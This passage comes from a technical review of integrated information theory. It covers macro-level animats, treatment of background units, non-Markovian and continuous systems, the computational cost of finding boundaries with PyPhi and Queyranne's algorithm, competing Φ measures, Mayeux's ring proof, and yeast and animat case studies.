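The revision reverses the result for the simple pair. The macro unit stays off with probability 0.997, so its differentiation is only about 0.004, and its score falls from 0.788 to about 0.004. The two micro units still score 0.005, which is now slightly higher. Mayner and colleagues varied the chance that a unit turns on when both are off, which is 0.05 in the table, and found that the macro unit scores higher only if that chance is above 0.096. The same revision gives a score of 0 to the error-free copying pair and to Mayeux's ring, so neither would still be a complex.

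### An animat at two grains

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, applied black boxes to a simulated agent, or animat, in a grid of 16 by 36 units. The animat is three units wide, has a sensor at each end and can move one unit left or right at each step. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting to one side, and a sensor turns on when a block is anywhere above it. The animat has to catch blocks of size 3 or 6 and avoid those of size 4 or 5. It makes the correct choice 97.7% of the time.

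At the macro level, its network has two sensors, three hidden nodes (A, B and C) and two motors. The hidden nodes all influence one another. The sensors only send signals to the rest of the network, and the motors only receive them. This design came from an earlier experiment in which the researchers evolved animats by selection and mutation.

They then built a more detailed version from 72 simple elements, nearly all logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The two sensors stay the same, but each hidden node and each motor becomes a black box of 10 to 17 gates. Signals take four small steps to pass through a box, and the output gate's state at the fourth step is the state of the macro node. The motor boxes output nothing on the other three steps, so the detailed animat behaves exactly like the simple one.

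The researchers analysed a moment when both sensors were off, A and C were on, B was off and the animat was moving left. They used IIT 3.0, so the scores are values of Φ:

| Description | Units inside the boundary | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | The 43 gates that make up A, B and C | 0.032 |
| Macro | A, B and C | 0.213 |

In both cases, the minimum partition cuts a single connection between two gates inside B. At the micro level this cut affects only those two gates, but at the macro level it also weakens the constraints that A and C place on B, which explains why Φ is nearly seven times as high there.

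At both levels, the one-way sensors and motors are outside the boundary. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors technically belong to the environment. This leaves 29 of the 72 elements outside, even though the animat could not see a block or move without them.

The outer limit is secure, since adding a sensor or any part of a motor would reduce Φ to 0. The inner limit is much less certain because the researchers could not test every subset of the 43 gates. They acknowledge that a smaller set, or a grain between the two, might have a higher Φ.

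They also looked for the causes of the animat's move to the left, which requires the left motor to be on and the right motor to be off. At the micro level, each motor's output gate has its own cause, and the combination has no further cause. At the macro level, the combination does have a further cause, the earlier states of A, C and one sensor, with a strength of 0.35 bits. The macro level therefore gives a single explanation for the action, but that explanation includes a sensor outside the boundary.

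When the researchers traced the causes back through 32 small steps, the output gates of A, B and C stood out every fourth step. This suggests a way to look for promising black boxes without first calculating Φ. But they had designed the boxes and made the environment change at the same pace, so the test shows only that the method can recover a grain someone built in.

The comparison between the two levels would also need redoing under the current rules. In 2020 the researchers made the same cuts at both levels, through the black boxes, so that nobody could raise the score by hiding a weak connection inside a box. Marshall and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the animat, now reject such cuts, because a system made of macro units should have no internal structure below them. They instead restrict what can be a unit, which prevents weak connections from being hidden inside one.

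The animat's black boxes appear to fail that restriction. The gates inside A, B and C form layers that pass signals forward, and the only loops the paper describes inside a box are in the motors. A set of gates without a loop scores 0, so it cannot be a unit. If the hidden boxes are feed-forward throughout, the macro description that scored higher in 2020 is no longer admissible. The micro description scores 0 under the revision by Mayner and colleagues because its gates are deterministic.

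### What the surroundings do during the calculation

Researchers studying the animat held its sensors and motors fixed in their present states while they scored the hidden nodes. A researcher could instead average over the background's possible states, or start the background in its present state and let it run.

The pair from *Intrinsic units* shows how much can depend on this. Take A alone as the candidate, with B as its background and both units off:

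| Treatment of B | Cause information of A | Effect information of A | φ_s of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in its present state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present state for effects, inferred earlier states for causes | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged, with on and off equally likely | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

If B is frozen off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on next whatever its present state, so A has no effect on itself. The second row follows the IIT 4.0 rule, which gives A some cause information, but A's score stays at 0 because its effect information is 0.

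Averaging changes the result. If B is on half the time, A's chance of being on next is 0.055 when it is off now and 0.5 when it is on now. A and B then each score 0.25 alone, while the pair scores 0.005, so the boundary would separate them. The pair would also fail the test for a macro unit, because each member outscores it, so the description that scored 0.788 would not be allowed.

The argument for freezing is that B is in fact off and A can keep itself on only with B's help, so averaging would attribute to A a power it doesn't have at the moment. But freezing also makes A's score depend on a unit outside the boundary, so the score can change as soon as B does. Some systems are less sensitive to the states of outside units. Mayeux proved that the ring is a complex whatever states the units outside each smaller candidate are in, although the proof covers only the IIT 4.0 rule for treating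 those units.

Freezing the surroundings causes a different problem when a time step contains several updates. Suppose A copies B eight times in ten and otherwise keeps its own state, while B always copies A. Both are off, and A is a candidate with a time step of two updates. If B stays frozen, turning A on has little effect, because A has only a 4% chance of being on two updates later. If B runs, it copies A's state at the first update and A usually copies it back at the second, so the chance rises to 84%. A's effect information increases from 0.03 to 0.79.

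Marshall and colleagues let the background run from its present state, so it can "percolate", carrying effects from one unit to another over a longer time step. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), by contrast, the same starting point makes the background causally inert with respect to the candidate. To avoid counting any effect twice, Marshall and colleagues assign each background unit to at most one unit of the system and replace with noise any signals that reach it from elsewhere.

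The rule for units seems to keep a robot's sensors and motors outside the boundary, even with a running background, where the motors affect the sensors through the world. A signal that travels through the world takes more than one small step, so the sensor receiving it would need a longer time step. But a unit can have a longer time step only if it already scores above 0 at a shorter one, and a simple sensor scores 0 because it has no effect on its own next state. The sensor would have to be part of a larger unit that sends signals back to it.

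### Grains with a memory

All these calculations need a transition table. Barrett and colleagues restate Barrett and Mediano's 2019 objection that many grains have no unique table, because the future depends on earlier states as well as the present one. Such grains are called non-Markovian, and the brain is non-Markovian at the grains researchers normally use to model it. The theory compares all grains, so the whole search is undefined if even one grain lacks a unique table.

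The error-free copying pair shows how this happens. Suppose a researcher can record A but not B. A's next state will be B's present state, which is the state A had one step ago. A's present state therefore does not determine its next state, and the researcher could defend any probability from 0 to 1 that A will be on next.

Someone who knows the full table for both units can avoid this problem by treating B as background in its present state and reading A's next state from the table. *Intrinsic units* extends this approach to macro units. It gives equal weight to each micro history that counts as the same macro state, which always produces one definite table for the macro units. This is a substantial reply, provided that the micro units themselves have no hidden memory.

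The drawback is that the macro table is partly stipulated. A system left to itself will not usually pass through all the micro histories equally often, and its earlier macro states may indicate which are more likely. Someone who recorded the macro states without intervening could therefore measure different probabilities and find a dependence on earlier states that the table omits. Defenders of the theory can accept this, since they already prefer intervention to observation. But this reply also requires a complete micro table, which nobody has for a brain. Marshall and colleagues say that in practice their principles can at most guide researchers towards likely complexes and units.

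Barrett and Mediano considered treating all possible past histories of the system as equally likely, a repair that needs no micro table. This works for A in the copying pair, because its earlier state is equally likely to be on or off, and therefore so is its next state, however far back the history goes. But it fails for a random walk, in which a quantity moves up or down by chance at each step and never settles into a stable pattern. The results do not converge as the researcher includes more of the past.

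In 2021 Kleiner and Tull suggested also using a system's entire future trajectory instead of only its next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that this does not specify the past states the calculation needs whenever it separates two parts. Suppose A turns on whenever B has just changed. To cut the signal from B to A, the researcher sets B's present state by a coin toss. But whether B has changed also depends on its previous state, which the coin toss does not specify. If a separate coin toss sets the previous state, A turns on half the time, and if B's two states always match, A never turns on. Following A further into the future does not show which case to use. The researcher could make B's whole past random, but that brings back the problem with long histories.

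A researcher could also record the missing past in extra units, so that the present state contains everything relevant. For A in the copying pair, that would mean adding a unit that stores A's previous state, which is what B does. The table would then be complete, but the candidate would no longer be A alone. The calculation is meant to determine whether B belongs inside the boundary, so adding B to make the calculation possible prejudges the answer.

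Barrett and colleagues think the only solution may be to abandon past and future states and calculate everything from the geometry of the present state. They recognise that this would give causal mechanisms a smaller role in the theory. It would also make the measure less useful for finding agents, since it appeals for that purpose largely because it might show what a system controls.

### Continuous quantities

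Barrett and colleagues point out a further problem: assuming that all states are equally likely beforehand makes no sense for a continuous quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. A uniform distribution over an unlimited range would have to give every interval of the same length the same probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but their total would be infinite if each interval's probability were above 0, and 0 if it were 0.

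Fixed limits would solve this problem, but researchers would still have to divide the range into separate states, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that the results must stay finite as the number of states grows. A pointer on a dial shows that they need not. In one version, the pointer never moves. In another, it jumps at each step to a random position within the same tenth of the dial. The effect information in the two cases is:

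| Number of states on the dial | Pointer that never moves | Pointer that jumps within its tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.03 |

The pointer's score depends on how finely we divide the dial into states. Without noise, the score rises without limit as the states become finer. With noise, it falls towards 0 because selectivity keeps shrinking.

Every unit must have exactly two states, so such dials cannot be units. The researcher would instead look for the division of the dial's positions into "on" and "off" that gives the whole system the highest score. But to set the dial to "on", she would still have to choose a probability for each "on" position. *Intrinsic units* answers this by counting the micro states and weighting them equally. This method requires the smallest units in nature to be discrete and have two states each.

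Barrett and colleagues consider integrated information theory's use of discrete units a poor fit with physics, whose most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields. The theory does not base its units on any finding that space and time are discrete at extremely small scales, though they may be. Barrett has proposed rewriting the theory for fields, with the electromagnetic field as the most promising candidate because it can take on complex configurations. Neurons would then matter because they shape the field, and a boundary would enclose a region of the field instead of a set of neurons.

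## The cost of computing a boundary, and the substitutes

A researcher who has chosen the units, the time step and the treatment of the background, and who has a complete transition table, still has to test every cut of every candidate system. As the number of units grows, the number of tests soon exceeds what any computer can do.

### Counting the tests

The simplest case is a symmetric cut into two parts. Each of n units can be outside the candidate, in its first part or in its second part, which gives 3^n arrangements. Excluding arrangements with an empty part and counting each pair of parts once leaves (3^n + 1)/2 − 2^n pairs of a candidate and a cut. Three units give six such pairs, one each for AB, AC and BC, and three for ABC.

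One-way cuts double the total. IIT 4.0 also allows cuts into more than two parts. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, count 4,140 ways to divide a network of eight units, 115,975 for ten and 4,213,597 for twelve, including the one that leaves the network whole. Each part can then lose its inputs, its outputs or both. A signal between parts survives only if the sender keeps its outputs and the receiver keeps its inputs, so each division into m parts allows 3^m − 2^(m+1) + 2 different cuts.

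The table gives the number of candidates with at least two units, followed by the number of candidate–cut pairs under each rule:

| Units | Candidates | Symmetric two-part cuts | One-way two-part cuts | All IIT 4.0 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 31 |
| 5 | 26 | 90 | 180 | 2,061 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 28,501 | 57,002 | 116,671,094 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 1.74 billion | 3.48 billion | about 6 × 10^18 |

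A computer testing a billion cuts a second would need about 190 years for the last entry, and the answer would hold for only one of the 1,048,576 possible states of the twenty units. Also searching over grains would multiply the work further.

Building the transition table by experiment is itself a large task, because a researcher has to put the system into each of its states, many times over if the units are noisy. The theory assumes that the units' next states are independent of one another given the system's present state, so the table needs only one probability per unit for each present state. For twenty units, that is about 21 million probabilities instead of 1.1 trillion.

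### What PyPhi can calculate

*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) describes the main software for these calculations, a free Python package. The version described follows IIT 3.0, which compares candidates by their Φ. The software must work out the causes and effects of every set of units inside a candidate, and repeat this after each cut. For n units, the running time can grow in proportion to n × 53^n, so adding one unit can multiply it by more than 50.

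They timed the software on rings of noisy units that each followed the majority of their inputs. With 32 processor cores, three units took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. If the time grew by the same factor from seven to nine units as it did from five to seven, nine units would take about 71 days. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units, presumably for networks with fewer connections, where the software can skip many of the calculations.

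The limit has hardly changed since then, and in 2026 Mayeux still puts it at roughly a dozen units. IIT 4.0 should reduce the computation for each test, because a researcher can find the boundary from φ_s alone and compute Φ only at the end. But it also requires many more cuts, as the table shows.

Some of PyPhi's shortcuts do not affect the result. For example, it skips any candidate that is not strongly connected, since its score must be 0. Other shortcuts reduce accuracy, such as the "cut one" option, which tests only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, in one direction or the other. For seven units this means 14 cuts instead of 126, and it reduced the time for the ring of seven from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes.

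Because "cut one" ignores some cuts, it can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it. This may not matter much to someone studying one system, but it can mislead someone looking for a boundary. A candidate made of two large groups with a weak link between them would score too high, while one whose weakest point is a single unit would be scored correctly, so the first could be wrongly chosen over the second. A second option ignores any causes and effects that appear only after a cut. Mayner and colleagues say it is often accurate, but there is no known limit on how far it can overestimate or underestimate Φ.

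### Finding the weakest cut quickly

Researchers can search much larger systems if they change the measure. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, define the loss from a cut as the mutual information between its two parts. This loss has a property called submodularity. If f(X) is the loss from separating a set X from all the other units, Y is a larger set that contains X, and z is a unit outside Y, then

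f(X ∪ {z}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {z}) − f(Y).

Adding a unit to a small set increases the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger one. This property comes from entropy. The more units are already known, the less uncertainty another unit can add.

An algorithm that Maurice Queyranne published in 1998 uses submodularity to avoid testing most cuts. For mutual information, it works as follows:

1. Start with any unit and add the others one at a time. At each step, choose the unit that shares the most information with those already chosen.
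2. Take the last two units, t and u. Of all the cuts that separate t from u, none loses less than the cut that separates u from everything else. Record that loss.
3. Any better cut must keep t and u together, so merge them into one block.
4. Repeat until only one block is left. The smallest recorded loss belongs to the minimum partition.

For example, suppose four units store the results of coin tosses. A and B share three results, C and D share three others, and B and C share one. The mutual information between two groups is the number of results they share. Starting from A, the order is A, B, C, D, and separating D loses 3 bits. After C and D merge, the order is A, B, CD, and separating CD loses 1 bit. After B merges with CD, separating BCD from A loses 3 bits. The minimum partition therefore separates AB from CD, and finding it took three recorded cuts out of seven possible ones.

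The number of calculations the algorithm needs grows with n³, where n is the number of units, instead of the 2^n of an exhaustive search. Hidaka and Oizumi confirmed that the two methods gave the same results for systems of up to 16 units. With 40 units, the algorithm took one second, and they estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. With 1,000 units, the algorithm took about 2.7 hours.

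All their data were artificial. In one test they simulated a chain of 30 oscillators and varied the strength of the link between the 20th and the 21st. The algorithm tended to cut the chain at that link when it was weak, and did so less often as the link grew stronger.

### Ruling out candidates

Even with a fast way to find the minimum partition, comparing all the candidate sets of units can be impractical. Forty units have about a trillion candidate sets, so testing them all at a tenth of a second each would take about 3,500 years.

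If the loss is mutual information, a researcher can rule out most candidates without testing them. Suppose the minimum partition of the whole system loses L bits. Any smaller candidate with units on both sides of that cut loses at most L bits when cut the same way, because removing units from two groups cannot increase the information they share, so it cannot outscore the whole system. The researcher therefore only has to search within the two parts, and can repeat the procedure on each. In the coin example, all four units together score 1, and the only candidates that can score higher are AB and CD, which score 3 each.

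This reasoning fails for φ_s. In the earlier example where A and C each copy B, the minimum partition separates all three units and the trio scores 0.5. Yet A and B, which that partition separates, score 2 together when the researcher holds C fixed.

Queyranne's algorithm also can't find the minimum partition in IIT 4.0. It requires the loss from separating a set of units to equal the loss from separating all the other units, so it can't handle one-way cuts. Without one-way cuts, a unit that only receives signals could end up inside the boundary.

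### Trying the algorithm on other measures

Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tested Queyranne's algorithm on measures that are not submodular. They considered three measures, which all compare recorded data with a model whose parts are disconnected. A larger difference means more integration. The measures differ in what the disconnected model leaves out:

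- Mutual information, Φ_MI, leaves out every dependence between the parts, past or present.
- Stochastic interaction, Φ_SI, leaves out the influence of one part's past on another part's present. It also leaves out any correlation between their present states that their pasts do not explain.
- Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, leaves out only the influence of one part's past on another's present.

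The more the model leaves out, the worse it fits, so Φ_G ≤ Φ_SI ≤ Φ_MI. Only Φ_MI is submodular. For the other two, nothing guarantees that the algorithm will find the minimum partition, so Kitazono and colleagues checked its answers. They used an exhaustive search for small systems and a long random search for larger ones:

| Data | Units | Measure | Check | Same cut found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
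| Simulated networks with random connections | 14 | Φ_SI and Φ_G | Exhaustive search | 100% |
| Simulated networks in two unconnected halves | 14 | Φ_SI | Exhaustive search | 100% |
| Simulated networks in two unconnected halves | 14 | Φ_G | Exhaustive search | 97% |
| Larger simulated networks of both kinds | 50 | Φ_SI | Random search | 100% |
| Larger simulated networks of both kinds | 20 | Φ_G | Random search | 100% |
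| Random sets of electrodes on a monkey's brain | 14 | Φ_SI and Φ_G | Exhaustive search | 100% |
| All electrode signals from the same monkey | 64 | Φ_SI | Random search | 100% |

The brain recordings came from the left hemisphere of an awake, blindfolded macaque. Kitazono and colleagues used them to test the algorithm, not to study where the brain divides.

They consider the few errors unimportant in practice, because the algorithm still found the second- or third-best cut, with a score close to the correct one. But the errors would matter in a search for a boundary. The two halves of these networks did not affect each other, so the true Φ_G was 0. In the failed cases, the algorithm separated a single unit from the rest and returned a small positive score, so a system with no integration would have counted as a possible whole.

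The results also apply only to searches without a correction for size. Kitazono and colleagues point out that even Φ_MI is no longer submodular when it is divided by the entropy of the smaller part, as in the 2008 version of the theory. They recommend testing the algorithm on small samples of any new data before relying on it.

### Balanced cuts in the brain

Toker and Sommer wanted to keep the correction for size. Without it, the minimum partition of a brain network often separates one electrode from all the others, which is hard to interpret biologically. They used Φ_G, but looked for the cut with the lowest Φ_G relative to the entropy of the part with less entropy. Their shortcut is to let the correlations in the data suggest the cut:

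1. Record the activity at each point in the network and calculate how strongly each pair of signals correlates.
2. Treat the correlations as links of different strengths and discard the weak ones.
3. Look for a division that crosses few strong links, compared with the total strength of the links on each side. Finding the best division exactly is also hard. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, which gives each unit a number instead of assigning it to a side, and then uses the numbers to sort the units into two groups.
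4. Calculate Φ_G for the resulting cut.

The method found the exact minimum partition in simulated networks of 14 to 16 oscillators and in small samples of recordings from monkeys. Toker and Sommer also simulated networks of 50 to 300 oscillators and cut each one in half, so that they knew the correct partition. The method found good approximations of that partition.

They then applied it to all the recording sites in two macaques, where an exhaustive search would probably take centuries. In both animals the cut separated sensory areas at the back of the cortex from association areas at the front. Normalised Φ_G for this cut was lower than, or nearly equal to, the value from a slower optimisation method that can take weeks.

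This result does not show where the brain's complex is. Toker and Sommer treated all the electrodes as one candidate and found its weakest point, but did not compare it with smaller, overlapping candidates. The complex could be the front, the back, some part of either or a group that includes both. They also chose the time lag that gave the highest average Φ_G, so they searched over the temporal grain, but the electrode positions determined the units.

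### Disagreements between measures

Each of these shortcuts may miss the minimum partition for its chosen measure, but a bigger problem is that the measures themselves disagree. The two pairs of units introduced at the beginning illustrate this: one whose members copy each other with occasional errors, and one whose members both copy C. A further version of the first pair keeps the same error rate, but nine in ten of A's errors now coincide with an error by B. If a researcher only watches A and B, the three measures give these scores, in bits:

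| System | Φ_MI | Φ_SI | Φ_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other, with independent errors | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| A and B copy each other, with mostly shared errors | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.55 |
| A and B both copy C | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Φ_MI gives the highest score to the pair with no connection between its units. This is a serious drawback, because Φ_MI is also the measure that makes the fast search exact. Φ_SI ranks the pairs more sensibly but still indicates integration where there is none.

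Φ_G correctly gives the third pair a score of 0, but only because A and B always match, so B's past adds no information about C beyond what A's past provides. If A and B sometimes miscopied C, B's past would help predict A, and Φ_G would be above 0 for this pair too. *Information Integration in Embodied Systems* (Langer, 2024) therefore introduces one measure for systems under an unknown outside influence and another for systems whose outside influences are all known.

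When the errors coincide, Φ_SI rises by about a third because it counts the coincidence as integration. Φ_G falls by about a quarter because its disconnected model can include the coincidence and so fits the data better. A researcher cannot tell from either score whether A and B have become more integrated. IIT 4.0 would not settle the question either, because it assumes that the units' next states are independent given the present state, and shared errors violate that assumption.

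Published simulations show the same kind of disagreement. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett, which used simple models to test several measures designed for real data. The same change to a model often raised some measures and lowered others. Two researchers with the same recordings could therefore favour different boundaries because they used different measures.

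### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues argue that none of these measures approximates the integrated information of a brain. An approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a known limit on how much they can differ. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for calculating a rocket's path, because physicists can work out the greatest possible error. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two. If Barrett and colleagues' objection about grains with a memory is right, integrated information has no defined value for a brain, so the measures have nothing to approximate.

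Kitazono and colleagues could measure how far their fast algorithm's result was from the true minimum of Φ_G. But Φ_G is a proxy for integrated information, and even a perfect search for its minimum would not make it a closer proxy.

The most successful proxy, according to Barrett and colleagues, is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. It is also closer to the theory than most proxies, because measuring it involves intervening in the brain. But it gives one number for the brain's recorded response and does not compare candidate systems, so its success is not evidence for any particular boundary.

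A defender of proxies could reply that a proxy doesn't need accurate scores to find a boundary, as long as it ranks the same candidate highest as φ_s does. Researchers could test this reasonable standard on models of up to about a dozen units by calculating both quantities for every candidate. Barrett and colleagues mention small logic-gate systems in which the perturbational complexity index was related to an earlier version of Φ. But a correlation between scores for different systems does not show that the two measures would give the same boundary within one system. Agreement in small models also would not guarantee agreement in a brain, where φ_s may be undefined.

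### A proof for systems of any size

Mayeux avoided the search by proving where the boundary lies in the ring described earlier, for rings of eight or more units. Under the odd-number rule, a unit that loses any input becomes unpredictable, which adds exactly 1 to the loss however many inputs it loses. On the effect side, the loss from a cut is therefore the number of units that lose an input. The same is true on the cause side if the number of units is not a multiple of three, because each state then has only one possible predecessor.

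To show that the whole ring scores at least 4, Mayeux ruled out every cut that affects fewer than four units. In a ring of eight, the lowest possible ratios of loss to the number of possible connections are:

| Units affected by the cut | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at least 0.114 |
| 4, in a particular cut into three arcs | 0.111 |

The cut into three arcs has a lower ratio than any cut affecting one, two or three units. The minimum partition must therefore affect at least four units, and the score is at least 4. Similar inequalities hold for the larger rings. Mayeux's theorem states that the score is above 4, but the printed argument establishes only that it is at least 4, which is enough.

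The second half of the proof concerns smaller candidates, all of which leave a gap in the ring. The researcher can take half the candidate's units, counting back from the gap, and remove the inputs they receive from the other half. At most one unit loses an input. With this cut, a candidate of k units can score no more than 4k/(k + 1), which is always less than 4. For seven of the eight units, for example, the limit is 3.5.

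No calculation could have established this result for every size. A ring of 100 units has about 10^30 states and as many candidates, and even a complete calculation for that ring would not establish the result for a ring of 101. Small systems can also give a misleading picture of how Φ grows. Mayeux first expected Φ for the ring to grow doubly exponentially, and built much of the proof on that assumption before discovering it was false.

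Language models wrote much of the formal proof, but Mayeux fixed the statements to be proved in advance. The Lean program checked every step of the boundary result, so the result's reliability does not depend on the reliability of the models. The preprint also makes a claim about exactly which sets of units inside the ring have irreducible causes and effects. That claim is based on exhaustive calculations for rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units. Lean has not checked it, but the boundary result does not use it.

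The proof depends on two features that real agents are unlikely to have: every unit follows the same rule without error, and losing one input makes a unit completely unpredictable. In a cell or a brain, most units would still be partly predictable after losing an input. How predictable they were would depend on which input they lost, so simple counting would no longer give the score.

Mayeux proved that no part of the ring scores higher than the whole, so a researcher would be wrong to leave any unit out. The ring is the entire model, so there is nothing outside it to include by mistake. An agent exchanges signals with its surroundings, and a proof about its boundary would also have to rule out candidates that contain parts of those surroundings.

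## What the method found in model cells and simulated agents

Researchers have tried the procedure on a model of a dividing yeast cell, on animats that play a simple game, and on abstract models of an agent coupled to an environment. They used IIT 3.0, an earlier version of the theory, or a simplified form of it.

### The proteins that control cell division

Fission yeast is a single-celled organism that grows, copies its DNA and splits in two. Marshall and colleagues analysed an existing model of nine proteins that regulate this cycle. Each protein is on (present) or off (absent). At every step, each protein that is on adds 1 to the totals of the proteins it activates and subtracts 1 from those of the proteins it inhibits. A protein turns on if its total is above a threshold, turns off if the total is below it, and otherwise stays as it was. The model goes through nine states that match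 the phases of a real division, then remains in the last one. Of its 512 starting states, 378 lead to that last state.

One protein, SK, only sends signals, which leaves eight that could form an integrated system. Marshall and colleagues began with the final state of the cycle and looked for mechanisms. In IIT 3.0, a mechanism is a set of units whose joint state limits the system's past and future states in a way that the set's parts do not. Of the 255 possible sets, the eight single proteins and 41 combinations were mechanisms, for a total of 49. The single proteins averaged a φ of 0.21, and the combinations averaged 0.05.

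They then scored each group of proteins as a candidate system. Of the 247 groups of two or more, only five had a Φ above 0, and three of those were local maxima:

| Proteins | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Those three with Cdc2/13*, Wee1 and Cdc25 | 0.001 |

These sets are nested, so exclusion would keep only the set of eight. The set of six scores lower than both the smaller set inside it and the larger set around it, so it is presumably a maximum only among the sets most similar to it.

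The scores come from PyPhi's "cut one" option, which tests only cuts that separate one unit from the rest. For three proteins these are all the possible cuts, because any cut into two parts separates one protein from the other two. For eight proteins the option tests only 16 of the 254 one-way cuts, so 0.431 is an upper limit on their score. The three proteins could score higher only if an untested cut reduced the eight-protein score to about a fifth of that value.

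Some independent evidence bears on the set of three. Earlier researchers had found that holding Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25 in their final states makes the network reach the correct final state from all 512 starting states. Holding those four proteins is therefore a good way to control the network from outside, but they don't form a mechanism within it because their joint φ is 0.

Marshall and colleagues also held the proteins fixed one at a time. Only fixing Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 increased the number of starting states that led to the final state, and these are the only three with a Φ of 0.090. Together, they push the four control proteins towards their final states. The network therefore produces part of the effect that an experimenter could produce by holding those proteins fixed.

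The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they agree on a set that exclusion rules out. The winning set can be found from the wiring diagram alone, because it contains every protein that can both influence all the others and be influenced by them, directly or indirectly.

### Whether the boundary held through the cycle

The wiring does not determine the boundary in every state. When SK is the only protein that is on, which does not happen in the normal cycle, the only local maximum is a set of six proteins that leaves out Rum1 and Wee1.

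The results were steadier within the cycle. Marshall and colleagues could not score the second of its nine states, because SK causes it from outside and no earlier state of the other eight proteins could have produced it while SK was in its present state. In each of the remaining eight states, the full set of eight proteins was integrated and was a local maximum. The number of combinations that counted as mechanisms varied widely, from 10 in the first state to 111 in the fourth.

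Marshall and colleagues conclude that the network maintains a stable border. The local maximum is stable, but exclusion requires the highest score among overlapping sets. They report that the eight proteins have the highest score in the final state, and that four different sets were local maxima at some point in the cycle. A stable local maximum does not rule out a smaller set having the highest score in another state.

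They also compared the full network with its "backbone", the smallest set of connections that produces the same nine states in the same order. The backbone's eight proteins together have a Φ of 0 because Rum1 and Wee1 no longer send signals. The other six form its largest integrated set, which is a local maximum in only three of the eight states. No combination of proteins in this set is a mechanism in any of these states.

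| | Full network | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the normal cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Largest integrated set | Eight proteins | Six proteins |
| States in which that set is a local maximum | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combinations that are mechanisms | 10 to 111 | 0 |

Observing the normal cycle cannot distinguish these networks, so the comparison supports the case for intervention. It does not show that the boundary around the full network is correct, because nobody has independent evidence that a cell running on the backbone would be less of an individual. The additional connections also make the network more robust, since more starting states lead to the final one. A biologist could describe the difference between the networks as a difference in robustness, without referring to a boundary.

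The model simplifies one part of the cell. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy* treats proteins as on or off, but *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* points out that two states are not enough when a unit has different effects at different levels of activity. The model is also deterministic. Under the 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues, every candidate made of these proteins would score 0, so there would be no boundary at this grain.

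Marshall and colleagues predict that, in real yeast, disabling the genes for Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 together would have a greater effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone. That experiment would test whether the three proteins act jointly, but it would not test the boundary around all eight.

### Animats in harder games

If integrated information is useful to an agent, evolution should produce more of it when the agent's task is harder. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, using the falling-block game that the macro animat also plays. Each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units. The researchers started with 100 animats whose units were unconnected, then selected and mutated them for 60,000 generations. They repeated this process 50 times for each of four versions of the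 game.

The tasks differ in how much an animat has to remember. The sensors have a one-unit gap between them, so only blocks of size 3 or more can turn on both at once. In Task 1, the animat can therefore tell the two sizes apart from a single reading, but it still needs two readings to tell which way a block is drifting. In Task 2, neither size can turn on both sensors, so the animat has to combine readings to judge size as well. Task 4 requires a memory of at least three time steps.

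| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average success at the end | Average correlation between Φ and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 |

Over the generations of each evolutionary line, integration (Φ) was much more strongly correlated with success in Task 4 than in Task 1.

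Φ was also significantly higher in Task 4 than in Task 1 across all 50 lines. Complexes were significantly larger in Task 4 only when Albantakis and colleagues used its seven most successful lines, whose average success matched that of Task 1. This makes performance comparable, but it compares the best lines of one task with all the lines of the other, so the evidence that harder games produced larger complexes is weaker than the evidence that they produced more integrated ones.

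A second set of experiments gives better evidence about the size of complexes. The researchers disabled one of the animats' two sensors in Task 1, so that the animats had to rely on memory to judge a block's size. Across all 50 lines, the complexes became larger and more integrated than with two sensors. Disabling one motor had the same effect. Random errors in 1% of sensor readings did not have this effect on average, although the 20 lines that coped best with the errors showed a slight trend towards larger complexes.

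These results depend on the limit of four hidden units. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that an animat with no integration could in principle solve any of the tasks if it had enough units and time steps. Integration helps a small brain because the same few units can serve several functions at once.

The results for Task 1 are awkward for anyone who equates an agent with a complex. In 13 of the 50 lines, the animats caught and avoided every block correctly, but in seven of those lines they had no complex, meaning that by the rules of IIT 3.0 they contained no single integrated whole. In Task 4, by contrast, all eight lines with more than 90% success had a complex, and the best animat without one reached 89.8%.

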